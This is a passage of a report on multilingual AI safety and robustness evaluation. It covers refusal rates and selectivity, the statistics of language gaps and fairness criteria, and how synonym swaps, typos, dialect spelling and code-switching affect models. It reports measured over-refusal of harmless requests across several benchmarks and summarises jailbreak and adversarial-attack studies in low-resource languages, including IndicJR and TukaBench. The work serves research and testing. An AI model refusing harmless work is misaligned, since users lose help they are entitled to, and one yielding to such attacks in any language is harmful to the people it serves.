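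A worst-case score reflects only one language, and it tends to get worse as a test covers more languages. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of requests safely in every language, and researchers try 100 requests per language. By chance alone, the lowest score will typically be about 85% in a test of 10 languages and about 83% in a test of 50. A developer who tests more languages may therefore report a lower worst-case score for the same system.

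### Refusal selectivity

All the chatbot measures so far have looked only at harmful requests, so a chatbot can score well by refusing too readily. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave almost no unsafe answers but refused many harmless requests in every language. Refusal selectivity corrects for this by subtracting the refusal rate on harmless requests from the rate on harmful ones. However, chatbots that behave very differently can have the same selectivity. One that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones scores 60 points, as does one that refuses 65% and 5%. The first is better at preventing harm but less useful to people with ordinary questions.

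Real models differ in this way too. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* compared two small open models in English and 11 other languages. One refused 94% of harmful requests in English but only 74% in Turkish. The other refused harmful requests about as often in every language, but it refused 6.4% of harmless requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. These problems need different remedies, but a single safety score would make them look the same, so it is better to publish both refusal rates alongside the selectivity.

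Selectivity also doesn't measure how good the answers are. A chatbot may answer a harmless question in Thai, but badly. *Who Pays More for Safety?* measures this with Safety Cost, which is how often a model without safety training gives a better answer than the same model with it.

### How much of a difference is chance?

Every rate comes from a limited number of test items, so some difference between languages would appear even if the system were equally robust in both. Errors in translation and grading can also distort the rates, but sampling error remains even when both are perfect. For two rates p₁ and p₂ from separate samples of n₁ and n₂ items, the 95% margin of error on the difference is approximately

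1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

If a classifier has an attack success rate of 39% in one language and 26% in another, each measured on 134 sentences (the average in Lent's experiment), the difference is 13 points with a margin of error of about 11. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 24 points, so the gap is probably real but could be trivial or very large. With 1,000 sentences per language, the margin would be about 4 points.

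A common shortcut is to check whether the intervals around the two rates overlap. The data company Welo Data runs a leaderboard of chatbot safety in 51 languages and tells readers to treat models with overlapping intervals as tied. This rule is too strict. In the example above, the intervals of about 31% to 47% and 19% to 33% overlap, yet the interval for the difference excludes zero.

The leaderboard has a more serious limitation. It uses 50 requests per model in English and 1,750 in low-resource languages, but the 1,750 are the same 50 in 35 languages. A request that gets past a model in one language is more likely to do so in another, so these answers provide less information than answers to 1,750 different requests would. The company also chose requests that maximised the gap between English and low-resource languages, and prioritised the languages with the largest gaps. Its figures can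 help compare models on difficult cases, but they would exaggerate the typical gap, and a margin of error doesn't correct for that.

When researchers use the same requests in both languages, they can analyse the answers as pairs. Some requests are harder than others in any language, and pairing removes this source of noise. For chatbot A, the margin on the 25-point gap is about 11 points if the answers are treated as unrelated, and 9 if they are paired. *SomaliBench Eval* uses 100 matched requests and estimates its margins by redrawing the pairs at random 10,000 times. When a model refuses all 100 requests, every redraw gives 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. For these cases, the study uses a different formula, which puts the true rate between 96% and 100%.

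Pairing also makes very small counts easier to interpret. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Tagalog had five unsafe answers where English had none. If language made no difference, each of the five would have been equally likely in either language, and all five would occur in the same language one time in 16, so this is weak evidence of a gap. For Swahili and Bengali, with eight unsafe answers each, the chance is one in 128, which is much stronger evidence. Studies of many languages require more caution, because in 70 comparisons with English at the usual 5% standard, three or four would look significant even if no real differences existed.

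### What would count as fair?

Statistics can show that a gap is real, but the pattern of scores a developer should aim for depends on what people think a fair system would look like.

The most intuitive standard is equal robustness, or a gap of zero. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) applies this standard to translation by defining an ideally fair model as one that performs almost identically whatever language it translates from. The main objection is that a developer can achieve equality by lowering performance in the best language. If a chatbot refuses 95% of harmful requests in English and 60% in Yoruba, cutting the English rate to 60% would close the gap without helping Yoruba speakers.

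Something close to this can happen by accident. *HerHealthEval* (2026) tested how well models recognise messages about women's health problems that need a doctor. One model labelled about 173 of 174 such messages as routine in both French and Arabic. Its answers in the two languages had an agreement score of 0.991 out of 1 because it made the same mistake in both.

Equality may also be out of reach while some languages have so little data. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, propose equal opportunity instead. They use results from many models to estimate the score that a typical model achieves in each language on each task, which they call its performance potential. They then divide a model's actual scores by these estimates and measure how much the results vary:

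coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the ratios ÷ mean of the ratios

If the potential is 80 in English and 40 in Yoruba, a model that scores 84 and 42 has a ratio of 1.05 in both, so it counts as even. This method also corrects for tests of unequal difficulty. In the data that Hu and colleagues used, Haitian Creole appeared only in one easy dataset, so a plain average ranked it among the ten best-served languages, while their method ranked it 34th. They studied general performance, but the same calculation would work for robustness scores. However, the standard comes from existing models, so if every developer neglects Yoruba, its potential will be low, and a model that does equally badly in it will count as fair.

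Another criterion is to prefer the system whose worst-performing language scores highest. This avoids the problem with equality, since making English worse does not raise the lowest score. By this standard, PaLM-2 was a better choice than ChatGPT in 2023. The objection is that the criterion gives the worst language absolute priority. A one-point gain there would justify a 20-point loss in Hindi, provided Hindi did not become the new worst case. Sampling error may also have determined which language came last.

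A minimum threshold requires every language to reach a set standard. It is easy to turn into a rule, but the result depends on the threshold chosen. Of the three chatbots from 2023, two pass at 60, only PaLM-2 passes at 65 and none passes at 75. A threshold also doesn't distinguish narrow failures from severe ones. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* highlights every language with an unsafe-response rate above 10%, which for Llama includes both Chinese, at 11.9%, and Yoruba, at 82.9%. Finally, a developer could meet the standard by withdrawing the product from the languages that fail it.

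The remaining option is to weight each language by its number of speakers:

weighted average = sum of (speakers × score) ÷ total speakers

Weighting each language by its number of speakers treats people equally, instead of languages. It would give more attention to large languages with few resources. These matter because, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), the under-representation of languages online limits how well AI can serve billions of people. But small languages would barely affect the score. Hindi would count about 300,000 times as much as Cherokee, so a system could fail completely in Cherokee without visibly changing its result. The number of speakers is also only a rough guide to the number of users, since many people who speak a smaller language use chatbots in a larger one.

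Weighting by speakers makes most sense for harms to ordinary users, such as a wrong answer about medicine or a refusal to help. It works poorly for deliberate misuse, because someone looking for a weakness can choose any language the system accepts, including one that few people speak. The worst-case score is more informative about that risk than any average.

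## Do small changes to a text do more damage in low-resource languages?

Small changes usually do more damage in low-resource languages, but the difference depends heavily on the model, the kind of text and the kind of change, and some tests find no difference. The broadest evidence for text classifiers comes from Lent's 2025 experiment with a multilingual version of TextFooler, a program that replaces words with synonyms until a classifier changes its answer.

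### The experiment on 70 languages

Lent used Joshi and colleagues' classes to group the languages into 8 high-resource languages and varieties (class 5), 33 medium-resource ones (classes 3 and 4) and 29 low-resource ones (classes 1 and 2). For each, Lent trained topic classifiers on top of as many as eight language models. Four were small monolingual models called Goldfish, trained on 5 megabytes, 10 megabytes, 100 megabytes or 1 gigabyte of text. The other four were multilingual: mBERT, two sizes of XLM-R, and Glot500.

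Each classifier faced two kinds of perturbation. One was the synonym search, which changed about 14% of the words on average. The other was machine translation into an unrelated language and back, which returns a slightly garbled version of the original. The main results cover only the 45 languages that all eight models had seen in training, of which 8 are low-resource, 30 medium-resource and 7 high-resource. These are the attack success rates of the synonym search for five of the models, in percent:

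| Model | Languages | SIB200: low | medium | high | Taxi1500: low | medium | high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, 5 MB | 1 | 84 | 90 | 77 | 84 | 85 | 82 |
| Goldfish, 1 GB | 1 | 50 | 45 | 34 | 65 | 73 | 70 |
| mBERT | 101 | 57 | 50 | 45 | 63 | 72 | 68 |
| XLM-R large | 100 | 39 | 34 | 26 | 58 | 64 | 58 |
| Glot500 | 511 | 42 | 45 | 33 | 52 | 58 | 54 |

On SIB200, whose texts come from Wikimedia sites such as Wikinews, all eight models were most robust in high-resource languages. With XLM-R large, the search succeeded on 39% of texts in low-resource languages and 26% in high-resource ones. Success rates varied a good deal within each group. If the spread that Lent reports is between languages, the 13-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain.

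Taxi1500, the Bible dataset, gave a different result. All eight models did worst in the medium-resource group. Five were more robust in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, two were equally robust in both, and only the smallest Goldfish model was less robust, by 2 points.

Lent does not explain the difference between the datasets, but the Bible is an unusual text in any language. Its wording is often archaic, so training on a lot of modern English or French may not help a model much with it. But in many smaller languages, the Bible probably makes up a larger share of the text available for training. Lent notes that the training data for Goldfish and Glot500 includes Bible text for some languages, and that some of the models were probably trained on some of the test passages.

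Translating a text into another language and back did much less damage. On SIB200, it changed XLM-R large's answer for 13% of texts in low-resource languages, 15% in medium-resource ones and 11% in high-resource ones. The gap between low- and high-resource languages was much wider for the older mBERT, whose answer changed for 34% of texts in low-resource languages and 14% in high-resource ones. The size of the gap therefore depends on the model as well as the perturbation.

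The choice of languages may have made the gap look smaller than it is. Each of the 45 languages needed about a gigabyte of text, enough to train the largest Goldfish model, so the eight low-resource languages in the main results have unusually large amounts of text for their category. Amharic is missing because mBERT was not trained on it. Lent found the same trends across all 70 languages, but the low-resource category in that larger group is questionable. Three of its 29 entries are forms of Norwegian, which is in class 1 in Joshi and colleagues' data.

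### Do bigger or more multilingual models help?

The smallest monolingual models were by far the most fragile. Lent concludes that both a model's size and the number of languages it has learned affect its robustness. Size is measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. XLM-R large has 560 million parameters and was the most robust model on SIB200, except in a few comparisons with the translation test. On Taxi1500, however, the synonym search succeeded less often against Glot500, which has 395 million parameters but covers five times as many languages.

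More training text also seems to help. The two largest Goldfish models both have 125 million parameters, but one was trained on ten times as much text. On SIB200, attack success rates were 6 to 9 percentage points lower for the model trained on more text. There was no such improvement on Taxi1500, where the rate in low-resource languages rose from 62% to 65%.

Lent also tried three models that each cover a group of related languages, such as IndicBERT for 26 languages, mostly from India, and SlavicBERT for four Slavic ones. They didn't consistently beat monolingual models of similar size, and they seldom beat the large multilingual models. This is discouraging for communities that hope to build a robust model of their own, because most lack the text to train a large one.

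The human check mentioned earlier covered only SIB200, where 75 of 80 altered texts kept their original label. One of the five doubtful cases replaced "people" with "tourists", which could turn a science text into a travel text. Lent did not have the Bible texts checked, so nobody knows how many of those alterations were fair. Only two of the eight languages in the check, Haitian Creole and Norwegian, count as low-resource in the study.

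### Five models of Arabic

Even within a single language, the damage depends heavily on the model. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* tested five models on classifying about 1,000 tweets as positive or negative. On unaltered tweets, all five models were between 87% and 99% accurate.

The most revealing test added diacritics, the small vowel marks that Arabic writers usually leave out. The accuracy of AraBERT, a model trained mainly on standard Arabic, fell from 94% to 2%. MARBERT, whose training text included many tweets in dialect, fell only from 99% to 94%. These are attack success rates of 98% and 5% by the formula given earlier. MARBERT lost less accuracy even though the test changed more of its text, 28.5% against 15% for AraBERT.

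Replacing letters with similar-looking ones, such as those that differ by a single dot, gave much the same pattern. AraBERT dropped to 0% and MARBERT to 86%. But MARBERT did worse than AraBERT when important words were replaced with synonyms, falling to 60% while AraBERT kept 81%.

AraBERT may have collapsed because the tweets used to train the classifiers contained no diacritics. Adding them in the test therefore partly measures how a classifier handles unfamiliar symbols, and a developer could avoid most of the damage by removing them before classification. Diacritics can also change a word's meaning, in which case a different answer may be right.

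Paraphrasing reduced accuracy by 76 points on average, but it changed 83% of the text, which is too much to count as a small change. By the study's own measures, the altered tweets were only moderately similar to the originals. The synonym test also changed as much as 82% of the text for one model.

The study tested only Arabic, so it can't show whether Arabic is more fragile than other languages. It also describes Arabic as low-resource, while Joshi and colleagues' data put it in the top resource class alongside English.

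### Maths problems with new numbers

The question is different for large language models, which have to understand a text and then produce their own answer. *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) turns 248 school-level maths problems in nine languages into templates in which the names, the numbers or both can be changed. Some versions also include an irrelevant sentence. Native speakers checked the translations and suggested local names, such as Zainabu instead of Carla in Swahili. Each problem has five versions for each kind of change, and the correct answer changes with the numbers.

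Changing the numbers in a word problem is a perturbation only in a loose sense, because the right answer changes too. But the reasoning stays the same, so a pupil who can solve a problem about 12 apples should also be able to solve it with 15.

Changing only the names made little difference. Changing the numbers did more damage, and adding an irrelevant sentence as well usually did the most. The median losses of accuracy from new numbers plus an irrelevant sentence, in points, were:

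| Language | Five closed models | Five open models |
|---|---|---|
| English | 8.8 | 7.7 |
| Chinese | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| French | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Japanese | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| Swahili | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Amharic | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| Igbo | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| Yoruba | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Twi | 13.5 | 12.1 |

Twi, a language of Ghana, lost about three times as many points as Chinese. Chinese lost the least of the nine languages, though, so comparing Twi with it gives the largest gap. Twi lost between 4 and 5 points more than English, and Swahili lost slightly less than English in both groups of models.

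Percentage points understate the difference between languages when a model starts from a low score. GPT-5 fell from 96.8% to 88.0% in English, losing 9% of its correct answers. In Twi, it fell from 46.8% to 37.9%, almost the same number of points but 19% of its correct answers. Qwen 3 32B, an open model, got only 5.6% of the original problems right in Twi and lost 3.4 points, or about 60% of its correct answers.

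The gap also depends on the model. When only the numbers changed, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 14 points in both English and Twi, while DeepSeek V3 lost 5.7 in English and 10.0 in Twi. Large losses in English may occur because the original problems have been public for years and models have memorised some of the answers. If so, part of the drop comes from memorisation having inflated the original scores.

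Newer models were generally more robust. Across all nine languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 85.4% to 71.1% when questions were given new numbers and an irrelevant sentence, while the later Gemini 3.0 Pro's fell from 90.2% to 85.4%. Larger models were not consistently more robust. They lost more in Google's Gemma 3 family, but the larger of OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models lost less than the smaller one.

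Robustness in high-resource languages predicted robustness in other languages equally poorly. On texts with new names, new numbers and an added irrelevant sentence, GPT-OSS 120B ranked third of 18 models in the four high-resource languages but ninth in the five African ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked twelfth in the high-resource languages and third in the African ones.

Xu and colleagues used a model to classify the errors that two other models made on problems with new numbers. DeepSeek V3 misunderstood the language in 1.2% of problems in English and 62.0% in Twi, but made arithmetic errors at about the same rate in both (4.0% and 3.2%). Gemini 2.5 Flash also misunderstood the language more often in Twi without making more arithmetic errors. These counts include problems that the models would have got wrong with the original numbers, so they explain the low scores in Twi better than they explain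 the drop. Still, weak arithmetic is unlikely to have caused the gap.

### Typos

New numbers in a maths problem are a laboratory test, whereas typos are part of everyday writing. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* used the keyboard-based MulTypo program to add typos to questions and passages for 18 open models. With typos in 10% of words, the average scores of the three model families fell by these percentages:

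| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0 (a gain) | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| French | 2.8 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| German | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Greek | −0.2 (a gain) | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Russian | 11.9 | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Arabic | 9.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Hindi | 9.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Bengali | 10.6 | 17.5 | 5.9 |

The study concludes that models are more robust in languages with plenty of data and a familiar script. Hindi and Bengali mostly fit this pattern, as does English for two of the three model families. For Qwen, though, typos hurt English more than French, German, Russian or Arabic. Typos also lowered scores much more in Russian than in Greek for Gemma and OLMo, even though Russian has far more text online. OLMo lost little in Bengali, probably again because its score started low, at only 20.3 before any typos.

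The scores combine several tasks, and not every task was available in every language, which may explain some of the irregularities. None of the eight languages is as poorly resourced as Yoruba or Twi.

In a smaller study, *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Typographical Noise in Yorùbá QA*, Okewunmi, James and Fajemila (2025) added artificial typos to questions in Yoruba and English. Performance declined gradually in English but fell sharply in Yoruba. At a noise level of 40%, GPT-4o lost more than half of its ability to answer, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar losses.

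A noise level of 40% is far higher than ordinary careless typing produces, and artificial typos can exaggerate the damage. In the MulTypo study, a small Gemma model solved 38.8% of maths problems when 70% of the words had realistic typos, but only 12.0% when the typos were not based on the keyboard layout. This is probably because models' training text contains many genuine typos. People judged MulTypo's typos more natural than random ones in most languages, but not in Arabic, so the Arabic figures are less certain.

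Typos copied from real writing also cause errors. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) took typos from Wikipedia's edit history in six languages and found that every model tested was vulnerable to them. The mT5 models were the most robust, probably because they were trained on a large amount of text, but size alone did not determine the ranking.

### Machine translation with typos

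Machine translation can be tested with typos in either language. In the MulTypo study, Gemma models translated more reliably from English with typos than into English from another language with typos. This suggests that a model recovers the intended meaning more easily when the text with typos is in English. The result is an average over several languages for one family of models, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a particular low-resource language.

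*Lius* (2026), a translation system for Kupang Malay, a language of eastern Indonesia, correctly translated a sentence containing "emudian", a misspelling of "kemudian" ("then"). The sentence was in Indonesian, which has much more text than Kupang Malay, so the result is consistent with small changes doing more damage in low-resource languages. A few chosen examples also can't establish an error rate.

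### Dialect spelling

A dialect can be low-resource even if the standard language is not. *Make Every Letter Count* (2025) examines Bavarian, which is related to German and has its own edition of Wikipedia. Bavarian writers spell the same word differently because they pronounce it differently or prefer another spelling. A model trained mostly on standard German may not recognise the word, even though it contains no typing error.

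Srivastava and Chiang (2026) measured one reason for this in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*. Language models read text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and an unfamiliar spelling tends to break into more pieces. For example, the German "Regnet es heute" ("Is it raining today") is "Regnt s heinte" in a South Tyrolean version. In their Italian samples, 51% of words split into three or more tokens in the standard language, compared with 75% in dialect. In German, the share rose from 49% to 57%.

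Arabic was different because the model, Llama-2-7B, already split 99% of standard Arabic words into at least three tokens, with barely more than one letter in each. Dialect text could hardly be more fragmented. A language may therefore show no extra damage from dialect by this measure because the model handles even its standard form so inefficiently.

Srivastava and Chiang also tested whether unfamiliar spelling contributed to the errors. They trained classifiers only on standard text and tested them on dialect. For German dialects, a classifier identified what the user wanted in 61.1% of requests. Training the underlying model on more ordinary German text raised this to 65.4%, and adding random spelling changes to that text raised it to 71.2%. The extra gain must come from training on altered spellings, since neither version of the text deliberately included dialect. In Arabic, the spelling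 changes helped less, and for recognising names they gave worse results than ordinary text. The Arabic dialects also differ from the standard in vocabulary and grammar, which training on misspellings can't cover.

### Code-switching

Code-switching is normal for many speakers of low-resource languages, but most available measurements involve large languages. In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on reading, general knowledge and logic questions in English, Arabic, German, French and Chinese, with some words replaced by their equivalents in another of these languages.

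Foreign nouns in English text reduced accuracy for every model. Llama 8B fell from 59% to 48% with Arabic nouns, and the larger Llama 70B fell from 70% to 66%. English nouns in non-English text often raised accuracy. Mistral 7B answered 35% of questions correctly in Arabic and 48% when some of the nouns were in English. ALLaM, a model designed for Arabic, gained only 1 point, from 51% to 52%.

The same kind of change can thus make a text harder or easier for a model, depending on whether the model knows the new words less well or better than the ones they replace. A Swahili speaker who mixes in English might get better answers than one who writes only in Swahili. This is an extrapolation, because Mohamed and colleagues tested no low-resource languages. They also used a language model to create the mixed sentences, which may not resemble what bilingual people write.

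Sterner and Teufel (2025), in *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching*, paired naturally occurring code-switched sentences from 11 language pairs with slightly altered versions and checked which version a model assigned the higher probability. Bilingual people consistently preferred the natural sentence, and larger models favoured it more consistently than smaller ones. Larger models have evidently learned some of the patterns of real code-switching, but this test does not show whether they can answer questions about such sentences.

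### When English suffers as much or more

The best-known counterexamples come from two general tasks in *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025), which also covers legal tasks. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the small model LLaMA 3.2-3B lost less accuracy in Greek and Thai than in Spanish and French after some of the words were changed, though its accuracy was still steadiest in English.

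The Thai result means little because the model scored 34% before any words changed, and guessing among the test's three possible answers would score about 33%. The model chose the same answer most of the time in Thai. The Greek result is more informative because the model scored 45% in Greek, higher than in Spanish or French.

A stronger counterexample involves Gemini 1.5 Flash, which answered questions about short passages. A model judge graded the answers from 1 to 5. After a program replaced up to 30% of the words, the average grade dropped from 4.94 to 3.88 in English, but only from 4.74 to 4.13 in Thai. The model started near the top of the scale in both languages, so a low starting score can't explain the smaller drop in Thai.

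However, the test may not have been equally hard in the two languages. The program used a separate language model to choose replacements in each language, and one model may have preserved the meaning more often than the other. A word can fit the context and still change the meaning, as with "polite" and "rude". If the English replacements changed more of the facts in the passage, performance in English would fall more for reasons unrelated to robustness. The result also depends on which language is compared with English, since performance in Turkish fell by 1.09, about as much as in English.

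Ioannou and colleagues inserted random letters into law exam questions and found that this hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers less in English than in German. Its multiple-choice accuracy was unchanged in English and fell by 4 points in German. On open questions, its grade fell by 0.12 in English and 0.43 in German. German is one of the best-resourced languages in the world, so this comparison is weak evidence about languages with hardly any text.

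### What the mixed results have in common

Damage from small changes seems to depend less on a language's resource class than on how familiar the text is to the model. The clearest example is the contrast between Swahili and Twi, both low-resource languages in the study. Gemini 3.0 Pro solved 97.6% of the original maths problems in Swahili, almost the same as in English, but only 77.8% in Twi. When the problems were given new numbers and an irrelevant sentence, its accuracy fell by 5.2 points in Swahili and 8.7 points in Twi. The same reasoning explains why English words helped in Arabic text and why MARBERT did well on tweets with unusual spelling.

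Resource class still matters because models have usually learned low-resource languages less well. It is a rough proxy for what a model has learned, and it is least reliable for text unlike the rest of the language, such as the Bible. The gap should therefore shrink as models improve in a language, which is consistent with the newer Gemini model's smaller losses.

Many of the apparent exceptions also come from unequal comparisons. A model close to guessing has little accuracy to lose, and a program that alters texts may make larger or more confusing changes in one language than in another. A cleaner test would start with texts the model gets right in both languages and have speakers confirm that each change is equally mild. Lent's experiment meets the first condition but could meet the second only for a small sample.

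Someone choosing a classifier for a low-resource language would learn more from testing several models on local writing than from the language's position on a scale of resources. In the synonym search on SIB200, the average difference between low- and high-resource languages for XLM-R large was 13 points. Adding diacritics, a different kind of change, produced a gap of more than 90 points between AraBERT and MARBERT, both tested on Arabic.

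## Do chatbots refuse harmful requests less often in low-resource languages?

Studies published in 2023 and 2024 found that GPT-4 and other chatbots of the time were far less safe in low-resource languages than in English. One of these studies found that harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, according to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues. Researchers have since tested dozens of newer models, mostly in African and South Asian languages.

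Most of these models still refuse harmful requests less often in low-resource languages. However, when they don't refuse, their replies are often incoherent or irrelevant rather than harmful. The gap in refusal rates ranges from almost nothing in some commercial models to more than 90 percentage points in a small open one.

### What chatbots do instead of refusing

A single refusal rate can combine three failures: answering a harmful request, refusing a harmless one, and giving an irrelevant answer. *SomaliBench Eval* shows how much separating them matters. It tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali, which has 15 to 20 million native speakers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified most of the replies, and the author, a native Somali speaker, classified the 34 that Claude declined to grade.

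| Model | English: refused | answered | unclear | Somali: refused | answered | unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 17 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 4 | 0 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 30 |

"Unclear" replies were empty, off-topic, incoherent or in the wrong language. If every reply that wasn't a refusal counted as unsafe, Llama's unsafe-response rate in Somali would be 93%, although it answered only 12 of the requests. Aya's refusals fell by 78 points in Somali, which would make it look much less safe, but its harmful answers also fell, from 17 to 4, which would make it look safer.

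Only nine of the 30 harmful answers in Somali were coherent passages written mainly in Somali, and all nine came from Gemma, which also refused most often. Better knowledge of a language can therefore lead to both more refusals and more usable harmful answers.

The models did little better with harmless requests. Gemma gave helpful answers to 32% of the 50 harmless requests in Somali, and each of the other three models did so for at most 2%. Much of the unclear output on the harmful requests therefore probably came from the models' weak Somali rather than a specific failure of their safeguards. Aya refused 34% of the harmless requests but only 5% of the harmful ones, which would give it a refusal selectivity of −29 points.

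A single person translated the requests, labelled the harmless set and checked the grading. Three of the models were also compressed, which may have damaged their Somali more than their English. Neither problem is likely to explain a fall from 100 refusals to 7, but both make the exact counts less certain.

### Sixteen models in African languages

Larger and newer models show a similar pattern. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) put harmful requests to 16 commercial and open models in English and several African languages. GPT-4.1 labelled each reply as a refusal, an unsafe answer or an irrelevant answer. The table gives results for some of the newer models, in percent. The African figures are averages over Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba. The remaining replies were irrelevant.

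| Model | Refused: English | African languages | Unsafe: English | African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7 | 83.1 | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0 | 53.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 | 79.9 | 10.9 | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.2 | 63.4 | 9.4 | 10.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.0 | 43.4 | 13.9 | 32.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.7 | 78.1 | 17.9 | 11.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B (open) | 90.7 | 77.3 | 5.4 | 7.9 |
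| DeepSeek 3.2 (open) | 83.0 | 61.1 | 11.4 | 18.5 |

Across all 16 models, the average refusal rate fell from 78% in English to 63% in the African languages. Irrelevant replies rose from 6% to 20%, while unsafe answers rose only from 16% to 17%. Ten models gave more unsafe answers in the African languages, and six gave fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate fell by 22 points, but its rate of unsafe answers hardly changed because irrelevant replies mostly replaced the refusals.

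The small average difference in unsafe answers depends on which requests it includes. Akinode and colleagues combined three sets: translations of a well-known English benchmark, versions of the same requests adapted to African settings, and new requests written by people in Nigeria. They report separate results for nine models. Averaging these gives the following unsafe-response rates:

| Set of requests | English | African languages |
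|---|---|---|
| Translated benchmark | 6% | 15% |
| Adapted to African settings | 17% | 20% |
| Newly written | 22% | 20% |

The gap is large for the translated benchmark and absent for the new requests. Developers may have trained their models on the benchmark's famous English requests, or on very similar ones, which would make English look unusually safe. Models may also be worse at recognising harm in an African setting, whatever the language. In addition, Akinode and colleagues wrote the new requests in English first and removed those that GPT-5.2 easily refused, which would raise the unsafe-response rate in English in particular. The typical gap may therefore lie between those in the first and last rows.

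Native speakers also labelled a sample of replies from five of the models to the same 50 requests. In Swahili, they labelled 62% as refusals, 29% as unsafe and 9% as irrelevant. In Amharic, they labelled 15% as refusals, 22% as unsafe and 63% as irrelevant. Most of the Amharic replies missed the point of the request, so the lower unsafe rate does not show that the models were safer in Amharic. GPT-4.1's labels matched the speakers' majority view for only 65% of replies, so its figures for any single language may be unreliable.

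Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports a much steeper fall for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but between 35% and 55% in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. This evidence is weak because the study used only 14 requests per language and the English requests were not direct equivalents of the others. The scoring also looked mainly for English refusal phrases, so a refusal in Yoruba could have been counted as a harmful answer.

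### Refusals of harmless requests

Akinode and colleagues also tested 100 harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones in the translated benchmark. On average, eight models refused 48% of the harmless requests in English and 40% in the six African languages. But the models also answered fewer of them in the African languages (33%, compared with 40% in English), because irrelevant replies rose from 13% to 28%.

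Comparing the two matched sets gives each model's refusal selectivity, again averaged over the six African languages:

| Model | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 34 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 52 | 32 |

Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished harmful from harmless requests equally well in English and the African languages. GPT-5.2 did slightly better in the African languages because it refused fewer harmless requests there (59%, compared with 72% in English). DeepSeek was the best of the three in English but scored 20 points lower in the African languages, mainly because it refused fewer harmful requests.

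The rates of unnecessary refusal are so high that strict grading may be part of the cause. The tests also used requests chosen to look suspicious. *HealMed* (2026) found that chatbots rarely refused ordinary medical questions. GPT-4o refused none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

Some small models refuse requests more often in other languages than in English, including the over-refusing model described earlier from *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*. That model answered in the language of the request at least 94.6% of the time, so replies in the wrong language can't explain much of the increase in refusals.

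### Twelve South Asian languages

*IndicJR*, the benchmark by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, is much larger, with 45,216 prompts in 12 languages, tested on 12 models. Its main result is also much more alarming, as the models' "jailbreak success rate" was between 93% and 100% when they could reply freely.

That figure comes from harmless tasks presented in an adversarial way. A model fails if it completes the task instead of refusing, even though the result harms nobody. The score may indicate how readily a model complies under pressure, but it doesn't measure how often the model gives unsafe responses.

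The closest figure to an unsafe-response rate is the share of plainly harmful requests that models failed to refuse when they could answer freely. GPT-4o had the lowest share, at 12%. Two versions of Grok and two Cohere models, which like GPT-4o were tested through their developers' services, failed to refuse 14% to 16%. The six general-purpose open models failed to refuse 17% to 21%. Sarvam 1, a model built for Indian languages, was no safer, at 18%.

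The commercial models did better, but the differences are small and there were only 60 of these requests, or five per language. The best and worst models differ by 9 points, which is within the margin of error of about 13 points if their answers are treated as unrelated. Five requests per language are far too few to compare languages. The main results also include no English rate, so they can't show whether the models were less safe in South Asian languages than in English.

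Here too, the failure-to-refuse rate seems to include some irrelevant or harmless replies. An automatic search for unsafe terms and planted markers found none in the answers of eight models, but flagged 15% of answers from each of the other two, Sarvam 1 and Qwen 1.5 7B. A word search can miss harmful advice phrased in ordinary language.

*IndicJR* also shows that refusal rates depend on the required response format. When the models had to declare in a fixed format whether they would comply, refuse or abstain, GPT-4o refused 65% of harmless tasks and Llama 3.3 70B refused 92%. Neither refused any when it could reply freely. A benchmark that uses only the fixed format could therefore make a chatbot look far more cautious than it is in ordinary conversation.

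### Choosing between fixed answers

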